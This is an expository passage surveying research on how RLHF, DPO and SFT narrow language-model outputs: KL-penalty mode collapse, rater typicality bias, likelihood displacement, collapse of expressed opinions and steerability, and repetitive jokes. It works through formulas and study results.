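A model that always says coffee gets 0.203 points more reward on average than one that says coffee and tea equally often. Its KL penalty is β times log 2, which is 0.069 points at β = 0.1, so it still scores higher overall than the even mix. At β = 1 the penalty would be 0.69 points, and the even mix would score higher.

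Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They calculate that at β = 0.1, a preference held by more than 70 per cent of raters gets a probability above 99 per cent. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish would want to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Their main point is that the distortion remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

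The reward gap between coffee and tea is 0.405 whether 60 per cent of people always want coffee or everyone slightly prefers it and chooses it 60 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward can't distinguish these populations, so it can't settle whether 60/40 is the right output. A model that never suggests tea ignores two people in five in the first population, but gives everyone the drink they slightly prefer in the second.

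The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. If an overconfident reward model assigned the coffee answer a lead of 4.05 points instead of 0.405, developers would need β = 10 to recover the raters' split. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β may therefore help correct for an inaccurate reward model. If two studies use different reward scales, β = 0.1 can also have a different effect in each.

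*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a much more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. It proves that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse", because the best model gives a nonzero probability to every answer that the reference model could give. The proof is correct, but it relies on an unusually narrow definition of collapse, in which an answer's probability must fall to zero. Tea at 0.03 per cent does not count as collapse under this definition, even though hardly any user will see that answer.

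### Answers that were rare from the start

Now suppose raters like coffee and tea equally, but the reference model outputs coffee 90 per cent of the time. The reward gap is zero and stays zero when divided by β, so the best model also outputs coffee 90 per cent of the time at every β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues emphasise the case of equal rewards in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) because it is so common with verifiable rewards. If every correct solution to a problem earns 1 point, an unusual correct solution never becomes more likely relative to the usual one. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference, which makes wrong answers less likely but leaves the odds among the correct ones unchanged.

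When rewards do differ, a small β has the opposite effect. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward 0.1 points higher makes one of two otherwise equal answers about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

They conclude that the objective specifies a collapsed model, so even a perfect training algorithm with unlimited data would produce one. This is convincing when rewards are unequal and β is tiny. When rewards are equal, their paper's title slightly overstates the case, because the objective preserves an imbalance that already existed in the reference model. If the reference model had chosen coffee and tea equally often, the trained model would too. The small loss of variety in Olmo 3's RL-Zero line is consistent with this, although the formula doesn't strictly apply to training without a KL penalty.

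The reference model's favoured answer can also stay dominant when most raters prefer another. Suppose the reference model answers "coffee" 99 per cent of the time, but 90 per cent of raters prefer "tea". At β = 1, the odds of "coffee" after training are 99 × 1/9 = 11 to 1, so the trained model still gives that answer 92 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues define preference collapse mainly by cases like this, where the reference model favours one answer so strongly that the reward has little effect.

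On this prompt, lowering β brings the model closer to the raters, up to a point. Below about 0.48, the model says tea more often than coffee. At about 0.32 it matches the raters' 90 to 10 split, and at 0.1 it almost never says coffee. No single β would match the raters on both this prompt and the 60/40 one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of switch in a small simulation with two good answers, where the reference model gave the lower-reward answer a higher probability. The formula predicted that the trained model's more likely answer would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

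Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real reference models are by sampling two responses to each prompt from models based on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing their probabilities. One response was very often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They think response length may be responsible, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of one half, a response ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less probable.

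This makes the measurement weak evidence about minority opinions. Any one long defence of tea may be very improbable, but there are many possible defences, and the probability that the model defends tea is the sum of their probabilities. One text can therefore be far more probable than another even when the opinions they express are equally common.

### Why reversing the KL term need not help

The penalty in RLHF is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the new model's answers. Swapping the two models gives the forward KL divergence, D(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference model's answers.

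GX-Chen and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible model can fit data with two peaks by minimising either forward or reverse KL. Forward KL's reputation for preserving variety comes from problems such as fitting a single bell curve to that data, where minimising forward KL stretches the curve across both peaks and minimising reverse KL puts it on one. A language model isn't restricted to one peak. In RLHF, the divergence also measures how far the model has moved from the reference, not how well it covers the good answers.

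With a forward penalty, the best model becomes

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If coffee and tea have equal rewards, they have the same denominator, and the reference odds of 90 to 10 again survive at every β. In the 60/40 example, the model says coffee 89 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and 98.8 per cent at β = 0.01. The forward penalty therefore slows the concentration, but a small enough β still produces it.

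Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a broad family of divergences, all of which leave the reference model's bias in the solution. GX-Chen and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, may have estimated the forward divergence when its designers intended the reverse divergence.

### Raters who like familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that, in addition to judging an answer's substance, raters favour text that is typical, meaning familiar, fluent and predictable. They cite psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged statements truer when they were easier to process.

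To represent this typicality bias, they use the base model's own probability as a measure of how typical a text is:

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term.) Putting this reward into the RLHF solution gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

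The bias raises the reference probabilities to a power. If α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the power is 5. Two equally useful answers whose reference odds were 60 to 40 then have odds of 60⁵ to 40⁵, or about 88 to 12. Odds of 90 to 10, which equal rewards alone left unchanged, become more than 59,000 to 1. Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a tie-breaker. When many jokes or stories are about equally good, it pushes the model towards the ones to which the base model gave the highest probability.

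They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, computed each response's log-probability per token under a base model, and tested whether the more likely response got the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

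This is good evidence that raters tend to judge more typical responses as more helpful, but it is less clear that this reflects a bias. Matching the pairs on correctness doesn't remove differences in clarity, completeness and grammar, and a clearer response may also be more probable. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect raters' preference for better writing.

The size of γ is even harder to determine, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, whereas the estimate of α used log-probability per token. If that means an average over the tokens, the bias adds only α/β divided by the number of tokens in the answer. At β = 0.1 and α = 0.57, γ would be 6.7 by the formula as written, but about 1.06 for a 100-token answer with the per-token average. The direction of the effect is the same, and even a small excess over 1 matters when long texts differ greatly in probability.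 But putting 0.57 into the formula would not reliably predict how much variety a real model should lose.

More data would not remove this bias, if it is one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that the effect persists as the number of comparisons grows, because a larger dataset only measures the raters' tastes more precisely.

### Scoring one answer at a time

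Paul Christiano has described a limitation that would remain even if raters were unbiased. The reward model scores each answer separately, so the score cannot reflect what else the model says, even though what people want often depends on it.

When a user asks a model to roll a die, any number from 1 to 6 is a good answer and deserves the same score. A model that always answers 4 gets the same average score as one that gives all six numbers equally often, because the average only weights each answer's score by how often the model gives it. A rater who sees a single 4 can't tell that the model always answers 4.

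Only the KL term in the objective depends on the mix of answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that this penalty is equivalent to a bonus for entropy, which favours variety, plus a bonus for answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. How strongly the objective favours varied answers therefore depends on β and the reference model, regardless of whether the user wanted variety.

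Christiano gives the example of best-of-N sampling. If all N answers are the same, the extra ones add nothing, but scoring each answer separately does not penalise the repetition. He thought RLHF would still reach a sensible random mix in the limit, but that this might take orders of magnitude more labels.

The formula suggests that small errors in the reward are the cause. At β = 0.1, if the reward for one face of the die is 0.1 too high, that face becomes 2.7 times as likely as it should be relative to the others. When raters are evenly split between two answers, it takes about 400 comparisons to estimate the reward gap with a standard error of 0.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.01, which would keep the odds within about 10 per cent, takes about 40,000.

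### Where training departs from the solution

All these formulas describe a model that has finished learning. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so the model's answers also depend on how training proceeds.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the path. They consider a model trained for expected reward alone, with no KL penalty, and derive how the odds between answers i and j change over time:

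$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's average. Two correct answers with the same reward have the same advantage, but the more probable one gets a larger update because the model produces it more often. This update makes that answer even more probable.

Suppose a model starts with two correct answers at 54 and 36 per cent and a wrong one at 10 per cent. The odds between the correct answers are 60 to 40. Under the equation, they drift to about 70 to 30 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1 per cent, and to about 83 to 17 by the time it has fallen to 0.1 per cent. The drift slows as the wrong answer disappears, because there is less and less advantage in being correct, but it never quite stops.

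Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable and say that a KL penalty only opposes it. That conflicts with the formula from GX-Chen and colleagues, in which equally rewarded answers end up with exactly their reference odds at any β above zero. The disagreement is partly about timing. A KL penalty determines the eventual odds, but a weak penalty pulls the model back only weakly, so a run can drift a long way from those odds before it stops.

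GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment looks like a case of such drift. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. According to their formula, the model should have kept the base model's odds between the two. But across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs came to give the same number every time. Most settled on 1, which the base model had favoured. Any run that settled on 2 had reversed the base model's preference, which the formula rules out when rewards are equal.

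Sinha and colleagues found something similar on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. GRPO put most of the probability on one region, even though the training included an entropy bonus. Both are toy tasks, but they are simple enough that the researchers know what an even result would look like.

On a more realistic task, ordinary training concentrated answers less than predicted. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a reward model and tested it on creative questions. Embedding distance fell 12 per cent, from 0.220 to about 0.193. The average number of functionally distinct answers went from 4.0 to 3.9 or stayed at 4.0, depending on the algorithm, and EAD rose. If a small β makes the ideal model almost deterministic, training stopped well before these models reached that ideal.

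The evidence on β also fits the theory poorly. Kirk and colleagues found an unexplained loss of diversity at larger β. When Xiao and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 1 under standard RLHF, the entropy of a Llama-2-7B model rose only slightly, from 0.92 to 1.05, and that of an OPT-1.3B model barely changed, at 1.85 and 1.84. These models had stayed very close to the reference at every setting, so there was little loss of variety for a stronger penalty to prevent.

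Xiao and colleagues' main result also contains a puzzle. They replaced the KL penalty with one designed to make the model match the split in raters' preferences, which amounts to rewarding entropy, or more varied answers. The trained models did match the reward model's preferences better, but in all 18 reported settings, covering two models, they had lower entropy than the corresponding model trained with standard RLHF. The team suggests this is because the practical version of their method concentrates on responses above a probability threshold.

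### A shared shift inside the model

Methods that train directly on preference pairs can also make the preferred answer less likely, because their loss depends on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose training lowers the probability of a preferred answer from 2 to 1 per cent and that of the rejected answer from 2 to 0.1 per cent. The preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen, but the model has become less likely to give either. The lost 2.9 percentage points have gone to answers that nobody compared. Researchers call this fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement.

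In *ECHO* (October 2026), Li, Javanmardi and colleagues traced an extreme version of the problem to a change inside the model. They trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four driving decisions, ranked by how serious the physical consequences would be. Their loss compared responses by their average log-probability per token and used no reference model. After training, the model picked out the best response in 99.5 per cent of 600 unseen lists, but when asked to write, it mostly repeated the meaningless string "textt".

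Just before a language model chooses a token, it represents the text so far as a vector, called the final hidden state, and converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Li and colleagues compared these vectors before and after training. Much of the change was a shift in nearly the same direction at every position, for every prompt, and in both preferred and rejected responses. They call this shift the common-mode offset.

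A ranking loss does little to restrain such a shift, because the shift affects both sides of each comparison almost equally. In four runs that collapsed, the shift lowered the scores of preferred and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7. (Nats are units of natural logarithm, and a fall of 15 makes a token about three million times less likely.) The shift also raised the score of one token at every position until that token scored higher than all the sensible ones.

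Several interventions support the claim that the offset caused the collapse:

- When the team added only the offset to the original model's hidden states, the repeated token came out on top at nearly every position they tested. Adding only the rest of the change rarely had this effect.
- Putting the offset into an untrained copy made that copy collapse too, but random shifts of the same size did not.
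- Hiding the shared shift from the part of the loss that deals with rejected responses prevented the collapse in the main Llama-2 setting.

Fourteen of 17 families of base models collapsed under this loss within six times the original training budget. Standard DPO also produced an offset, but it did not cause collapse even at three times the budget. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse, so Li and colleagues concluded that DPO's reference model was not what protected it. They attribute the difference to the size of the per-token gap that each loss keeps rewarding. DPO adds up the log-probabilities over a whole response, so a small gap at each token is enough. SimPO, a popular method that averages over tokens and uses no reference model, collapsed when the team trained all the weights of two base models for three times the budget, but not when they followed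 its official recipe from a model that had already been through SFT.

The offset does not explain why a model gives everybody the same sensible advice, which is a subtler fault than repeating one string. But it does show that a good ranking score can be a poor guide to what a model writes. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, the runs that ranked unseen responses best produced the writing that two public reward models least often scored above the base model's.

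## What happens to the range of opinions a model expresses?

Fine-tuned models often express one opinion on questions where people disagree. Strong training towards one view can also make a model worse at giving the opposite view on request, although it keeps more of that ability in free writing than in multiple-choice tests. Both problems can occur after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as after preference training.

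A model's opinions can change in three ways. Suppose a survey asks how much people worry about crime, with answers from 1 ("a great deal") to 4 ("not at all"). Training might move a model's average answer from 2 to 3, which is a shift in opinion. It might leave the average at 2 but make the model choose 2 every time, which narrows the range of its answers. Training might also make the model lose steerability, so that it still chooses 2 when told to answer as someone who never worries about crime.

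Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use the term "default collapse" for a model's tendency to concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify one. They stress that this need not reduce steerability, since a model could favour one view by default and still give any other on request.

### Comparing models with opinion polls

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of Americans on 1,498 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from 15 Pew Research Center polls, which also recorded respondents' age, income, politics and religion, so the team could compare each model with the public as a whole and with 60 demographic groups.

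They did not have to sample many answers. They gave the model a question with lettered options, read off the probability of each letter, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They then scored how well the model's distribution matched people's:

$$\text{alignment}=\text{average over questions of}\;\left(1-\frac{W(D_{\text{model}},D_{\text{people}})}{N-1}\right)$$

N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability one step along the scale counts as a distance of 1. Identical distributions get a score of 1.

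The score falls both when a model's answers shift away from the public's and when their range narrows. Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose answers 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model that chooses them 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the time scores 0.67. A model that always chooses 2 matches the public's average but scores only 0.73, because it never gives the other answers.

These are the scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and two of its successors, compared with different political groups:

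| Respondents | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, expressed opinions closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. But it matched even liberals' opinions less well than the base model did, so a shift to the left cannot fully explain the poorer match.

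Much of the remaining change was a narrowing of the range of opinions the model expressed. Text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99 per cent of the probability to one option, such as approval of Joe Biden. To test whether it was repeating a group's most common opinion, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution around its most popular answers. On contentious topics, the model's answers closely matched the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates. A test that looked only at majority views would have rated the model highly representative of Democrats, although it no longer reflected the disagreement among them.

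Each of the 60 groups matched the public's opinions better than any of the nine models did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

It is unclear how much of this came from RLHF, because the companies disclosed too little about their training. Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained without RLHF, stayed closer to the base model. But the earlier text-davinci-001 scored only 0.716 with moderates, not far above text-davinci-003, and AI21's model tuned on human feedback behaved much like the base models.

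The choice of raters may also have mattered. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid, which roughly fits the crowdworkers described in an OpenAI paper. Almost none of those workers were 65 or older, an age group that every model represented poorly. The team does not claim that the raters caused the pattern, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models. The tuned models' liberal lean did not extend to religion, where text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives.

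Santurkar and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Perez and others used language models to write contentious questions and put them to other models. Models tuned on human feedback often took left-leaning and pro-environmental positions, and models expressed strong views on some topics, such as gun rights. This method can show a shift in opinion, but comparing a model with a group's dominant view cannot show whether the model still reflects disagreements within the group.

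The team also tested whether models could be steered to represent the opinions of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They told each model which group to represent through an earlier survey answer, a short biography or an instruction to pretend, and used the best result for each question. Most models moved modestly closer to the requested group, but usually by similar amounts for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. Text-davinci-002 ended with the smallest gap, so fine-tuning does not always leave a model less steerable than a base model.

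### Differences between simulated people

A poll can produce varied answers even when the people polled don't disagree. If everyone in a group chooses randomly between red and blue, their answers look as varied as those of a group in which half always choose red and half always choose blue, but only the second group contains people with different views.

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) designed two tests to tell these cases apart. They compared five pairs of open models with seven billion parameters. One model in each pair had been through RLHF or similar training on AI-generated preferences, and the other had received less of this training or none.

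In the first test, 150 simulated people each chose a colour twice for each of 199 words, such as "tomato" and "optimism". The researchers measured how much the distance between one person's two choices differed from the distance between different people's choices. Real people scored 15.82, and no model came close. After allowing for differences between model families, the preference-trained models scored 0.495 lower on average than their counterparts. If that figure is in the same units as the human score, the drop is about 3 per cent of the human level, and most of the gap between models and people would exist without preference training.

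The second test asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. A statistical model then estimated the probability that a simulated population held more than one concept of each. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the probability for models by 0.079 on average. A few models without preference training matched people, but models in general did not disagree more about politicians than about animals, as people did.

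The comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of preference training. Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct, for example, are separately fine-tuned versions of one base model, so differences in their other training data could also affect the results. The researchers left two models out of the colour test and one out of the similarity test because they gave too many invalid answers. There were also exceptions, including Gemma models at some temperatures.

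Telling the models to answer as a person of a given age, race, gender, home town and job did not solve the problem. Unrelated or scrambled sentences from Wikipedia did more to increase the variety of answers. That is a poor sign for anyone who wants to replace survey respondents with models, because such sentences can add noise but contain no information about what a 60-year-old nurse thinks.

### The range of claims in newer models

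In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) studied claims about the world instead of survey opinions. They asked 27 models from four families about 155 topics, from free speech to the Berlin Wall, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. Another model divided the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a classifier grouped claims that meant the same thing.

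The team then calculated an effective number of claims for each model and topic as the exponential of the entropy, just as the Vendi score does for answers. Because a wide-ranging model has more rare claims left to find, they compared samples that covered a similar share of each model's claims, not samples of the same size.

Newer models generally had a wider range than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 had the widest range, with an average of 2,621 effective claims. Up to 40 pages from a Google search contained 3,110, or 18.7 per cent more, and this probably understates the gap because the search results covered a smaller share of the claims available. Giving a model web pages to read before it answered raised the estimated average from about 940 to 1,600.

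Larger models expressed a narrower range of claims than smaller ones. The models also reflected English-language accounts more than local ones. The team compared claims about eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. For five countries, significantly more of the range matched the English version, and the local version had no significant lead for any country. All the requests were in English, so the comparison does not show what users writing in Hindi or Portuguese would get.

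This is encouraging evidence against the idea that each generation of models is narrower than the last, but it reveals little about preference training, because the study did not test base models and newer models also differ in size, data and many other ways. A wider range of claims is not always better, since the measure does not account for whether they are true.

The newest models in that study date from 2025. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested frontier models in two domains and found that the models often reduced large sets of valid answers to a few standard ones. This is compatible with the upward trend, because a model can give a wider range of answers than its predecessors and still leave out most of the valid ones.

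On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, the "Think" line of Olmo 3 models lost 78 per cent of the base model's embedding distance. Yet in tests by Karouzos and colleagues, its answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether the model was expressing several views or being incoherent. In the "Instruct" line, answers agreed more often than they contradicted each other, which the researchers interpret as a loss of variety in the positions themselves.

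### Training towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested directly whether training a model towards one view affects its ability to express another. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. Each has two reasonable answers, one for each end, or pole, of a cultural value:

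| Value | One pole | The other pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Equal say | Deference to hierarchy |
| Individualism | Loyalty to the group | Personal autonomy |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexibility | Predictability |
| Achievement | Care and quality of life | Competition and success |
| Time orientation | Past and present commitments | Future benefits |
| Indulgence | Restraint | Enjoyment |

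For each value, the team trained one copy of a model towards each pole, making 12 runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They trained on 1,417 questions and held out 1,536 for testing, including every question about work or family. For instance, a model trained to defer to teachers was tested on questions about deferring to a boss.

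The team measured the model's default with a neutral prompt. To test steerability, they described one pole and told the model that it must answer accordingly, whatever it would otherwise recommend. They then did the same for the other pole, and counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. To test recognition, they described a pole and asked which answer matched it, again requiring success with both poles. They averaged over both orders of the two options so that a habit of choosing option A could not explain the results.

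These are the averages for Llama-3.1 on questions outside the training set. The last column shows the effect of the later repair:

| Measure | Original model | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer is on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both matching answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default in free writing (4 = balanced, 7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
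| Following instructions in free writing (7 = fully) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Default collapse reached 99 per cent on both work and family, almost as complete as on new questions from familiar subjects. The models had therefore learned something more general than answers about particular topics. Steerability had fallen to 27 per cent after only 48 training updates.

The collapse also appeared in free writing, although all the training questions were multiple-choice. A judge model rated open answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average rating moved about 70 per cent of the way from a balanced position to the trained extreme.

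The SFT models remained much more steerable in free writing than when they had to pick a letter, where they almost never followed both instructions. When the team told them to write an argument for the side opposite to their training, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12. That is a clear loss, but the answers still leaned towards the requested view, since a score of 4 is neutral. A user who asks for an essay would therefore notice a milder problem than the 0.9 per cent figure suggests.

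### How the loss depends on optimisation

DPO gives the clearest evidence that default collapse can occur without much loss of steerability. At every β tested, the models' defaults ended up almost entirely on the trained side. But steerability and recognition stayed above 80 per cent at β = 2, where optimisation was weaker, and fell below 25 per cent at β = 0.05.

With RLHF, the default depended more on β. The trained side was the default on 52 per cent of questions at β = 0.2, 69 per cent at 0.05 and 90 per cent at 0.02. At the larger values of β, models often kept their original default even when the reward favoured the other side. In the multiple-choice tests, steerability fell during training at every β, and fell faster when β was small.

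Free writing did not show the same relation to β. Longer training reduced steerability, but the runs with the smallest β ended up the most steerable, with an average score of 5.38 at β = 0.001 compared with 4.31 at β = 0.1. Prolonged one-sided training fairly clearly does damage, but it is less clear that a stronger KL penalty protects against it.

The RLHF percentages also call for some caution, because the team trained the models to give whole sentences but tested them by comparing the probabilities of the letters A and B. At β = 0.1, the models gave those two letters only 13 per cent of the probability on average, so the comparison left out most of what they might have said. The judge also rejected 31 per cent of their free answers as malformed. Some of the apparent loss of steerability could therefore have been a more general loss of the ability to answer properly.

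This problem does not explain the SFT results. In the six SFT runs where the models still assigned at least 80 per cent of the probability to the letters, steerability was 0.9 per cent or lower.

Disagreement among the training labels did not always prevent collapse, and RLHF again amplified the majority view. At the smallest β, when 75 per cent of the labels favoured one side, the model's default was on that side for 93 per cent of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55 to 45 split, the default was on the majority side for 70 per cent of questions.

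### Can't or won't?

A model that ignores an instruction may be unable to recognize which answer the instruction calls for, or it may recognize the answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. In most cases where steering failed, the model also failed to recognize the answer when tested. It recognized the answer but didn't give it on only a smaller group of questions, so the team concluded that refusal explained little of the loss.

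They then tried to restore recognition in the Llama-3.1 models that had collapsed under SFT by training them only on questions about which answer matched a stated principle. After a small number of updates, both recognition and steerability were above 90 per cent. The models mostly kept their trained defaults. One exception was the run trained towards past and present commitments, where the default was on the trained side for only 35 per cent of questions afterwards.

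The repair shows that the training had not erased the ability to express the other view. It doesn't prove that a loss of recognition had caused the loss of steerability. As the researchers point out, the prompts for the two tasks were very similar, so practice on one may have helped with the other.

There is also a simpler explanation for the low recognition scores. SFT had trained the models to choose the same side in every two-option question. A model that did the same in the recognition test would get one pole right and the other wrong, and the question would count as unrecognised. Guessing separately each time would pass about 25 per cent of questions, but the trained models passed only 11 per cent. This suggests that they systematically favoured the trained answer, more than that they were confused about what the answers meant. The free writing also supports this explanation, because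 a model is unlikely to be able to argue for a view it cannot identify.

A follow-up with political questions also weakens the link between recognition and steerability. The team collected 719 Pew questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposing majorities, and trained models towards one group or the other:

| Political questions | Original model | After SFT | After recognition training |
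|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer is on the trained side | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| Follows both instructions | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Recognises both matching answers | 13% | 33% | 64% |

Here SFT improved recognition but reduced steerability. The original model could also follow both instructions on far more questions than it could recognise, so recognition can't have been necessary for steering. The original model already leaned liberal, giving the liberal group's answer to 82 per cent of the questions; the 50 per cent in the table is an average over training in both directions. Recognition training still helped again, making the models more steerable than they were originally.

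The researchers deliberately made all this training one-sided to isolate one pressure, and they do not present their models as typical products. A commercial assistant learns from many kinds of request, including some that ask it to adopt a point of view, and those examples may protect its steerability. The researchers also ran each setting only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary by chance. The experiment is good evidence that narrow training can damage steerability, but it does not show how much steerability ordinary assistants have lost.

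### One answer with several positions

Most of these studies compare separate answers and treat each as expressing one view. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) considers whether a tuned model may instead present several views in a single answer. Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers, taken together, have the same mix of views as a population. Overton pluralism means that one answer sets out the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.

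Suppose someone asks ten times whether a town should close its high street to cars. A base model answers yes five times, no three times, and goes off topic twice. A tuned model explains both sides every time. Its answers are nearly identical, so the embedding distance between them is lower, but every reader sees both positions, while most of the base model's readers see only one. The study accounts for this by labelling answers "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

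This is a serious objection to using similarity between answers as a measure of lost opinions. It could explain the Instruct result on PRISM, because answers that all explain the same two sides would be similar to one another. Labelling the positions in each answer would help test this explanation.

Multiple-choice polls are limited because they give a model no room to explain both sides. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the opinions they measured with such polls would appear in ordinary conversation.

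The objection does not explain all the evidence. Dierking and colleagues had a judge rate the position taken in each free answer, and a balanced answer would have scored 4. Their trained models scored about 6, so they were mostly taking sides. Wright and colleagues counted every claim within an answer, so a model got full credit for including several views, and they still found a wider range in the search results than in the models' answers. An answer can also mention two sides while leaving out a third, or give one side much more space than the other.

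### Should an assistant mirror the public?

A model that stands in for survey respondents should reproduce their disagreements. It is much less clear that an assistant should. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, an assistant that mirrored the split would randomly give six users in ten the majority view and four the minority view, without telling any of them that people disagree.

Santurkar and colleagues offer their scores as a way to examine models and warn against treating high scores as a target. A model that matched some groups perfectly would repeat those groups' racist views. No model could match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion at the same time. Developers would also have to decide whose opinions to match, since the polls cover only the United States and an assistant may have users anywhere.

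An assistant cannot avoid having some default position. Santurkar and colleagues argue that any response to a subjective question, even a refusal, conveys an opinion that may influence the user. If millions of people consult the same model, a consistent leaning could affect public debate more than any one person's opinion would.

Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default as long as users can override it. An assistant might suggest a recipe with meat to someone it knows nothing about, but it should stop once it learns the user is vegan. They consider losing steerability worse than default collapse, because an assistant that can't be steered is useful only to people who already share its default. They also propose a training objective, stance-distribution matching, that lets developers choose how often each view appears.

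Steerability also has risks. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model that readily adopts each user's politics could create echo chambers and increase polarisation. An assistant could reduce that risk by making a conservative or liberal case when asked, without assuming that a user only wants to hear their own side.

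## What happens to style and creative expression?

Fine-tuned models tend to reuse a few jokes, verse forms and metaphors, and their book reviews are mostly favourable. The clearest comparison of a base model with its own fine-tuned versions suggests that both SFT and preference training contribute to this narrowing. Models from different companies also write similar things, which preference training alone can't explain.

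### Twenty-five jokes

In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke roughly a thousand times in early 2023. They used ten wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and started a new conversation each time, so the model had no record of its earlier jokes. They then grouped jokes that made the same pun in slightly different words.

Of the 1,008 jokes collected, 917 were versions of the same 25. The four most common jokes accounted for 502, just under half. One joke, about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field, came up 140 times. The form varied even less than the content, since all but one of the jokes consisted of a question and an answer.

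An ordinary internet search turns up all 25 jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting had suspected that ChatGPT was picking from a fixed list, but random picks would have produced more even counts. About half of the remaining jokes were altered versions of familiar ones. In one, a man puts his money in a blender to make time fly, mixing up a joke about blending a watch with another about freezing money to get cold hard cash.

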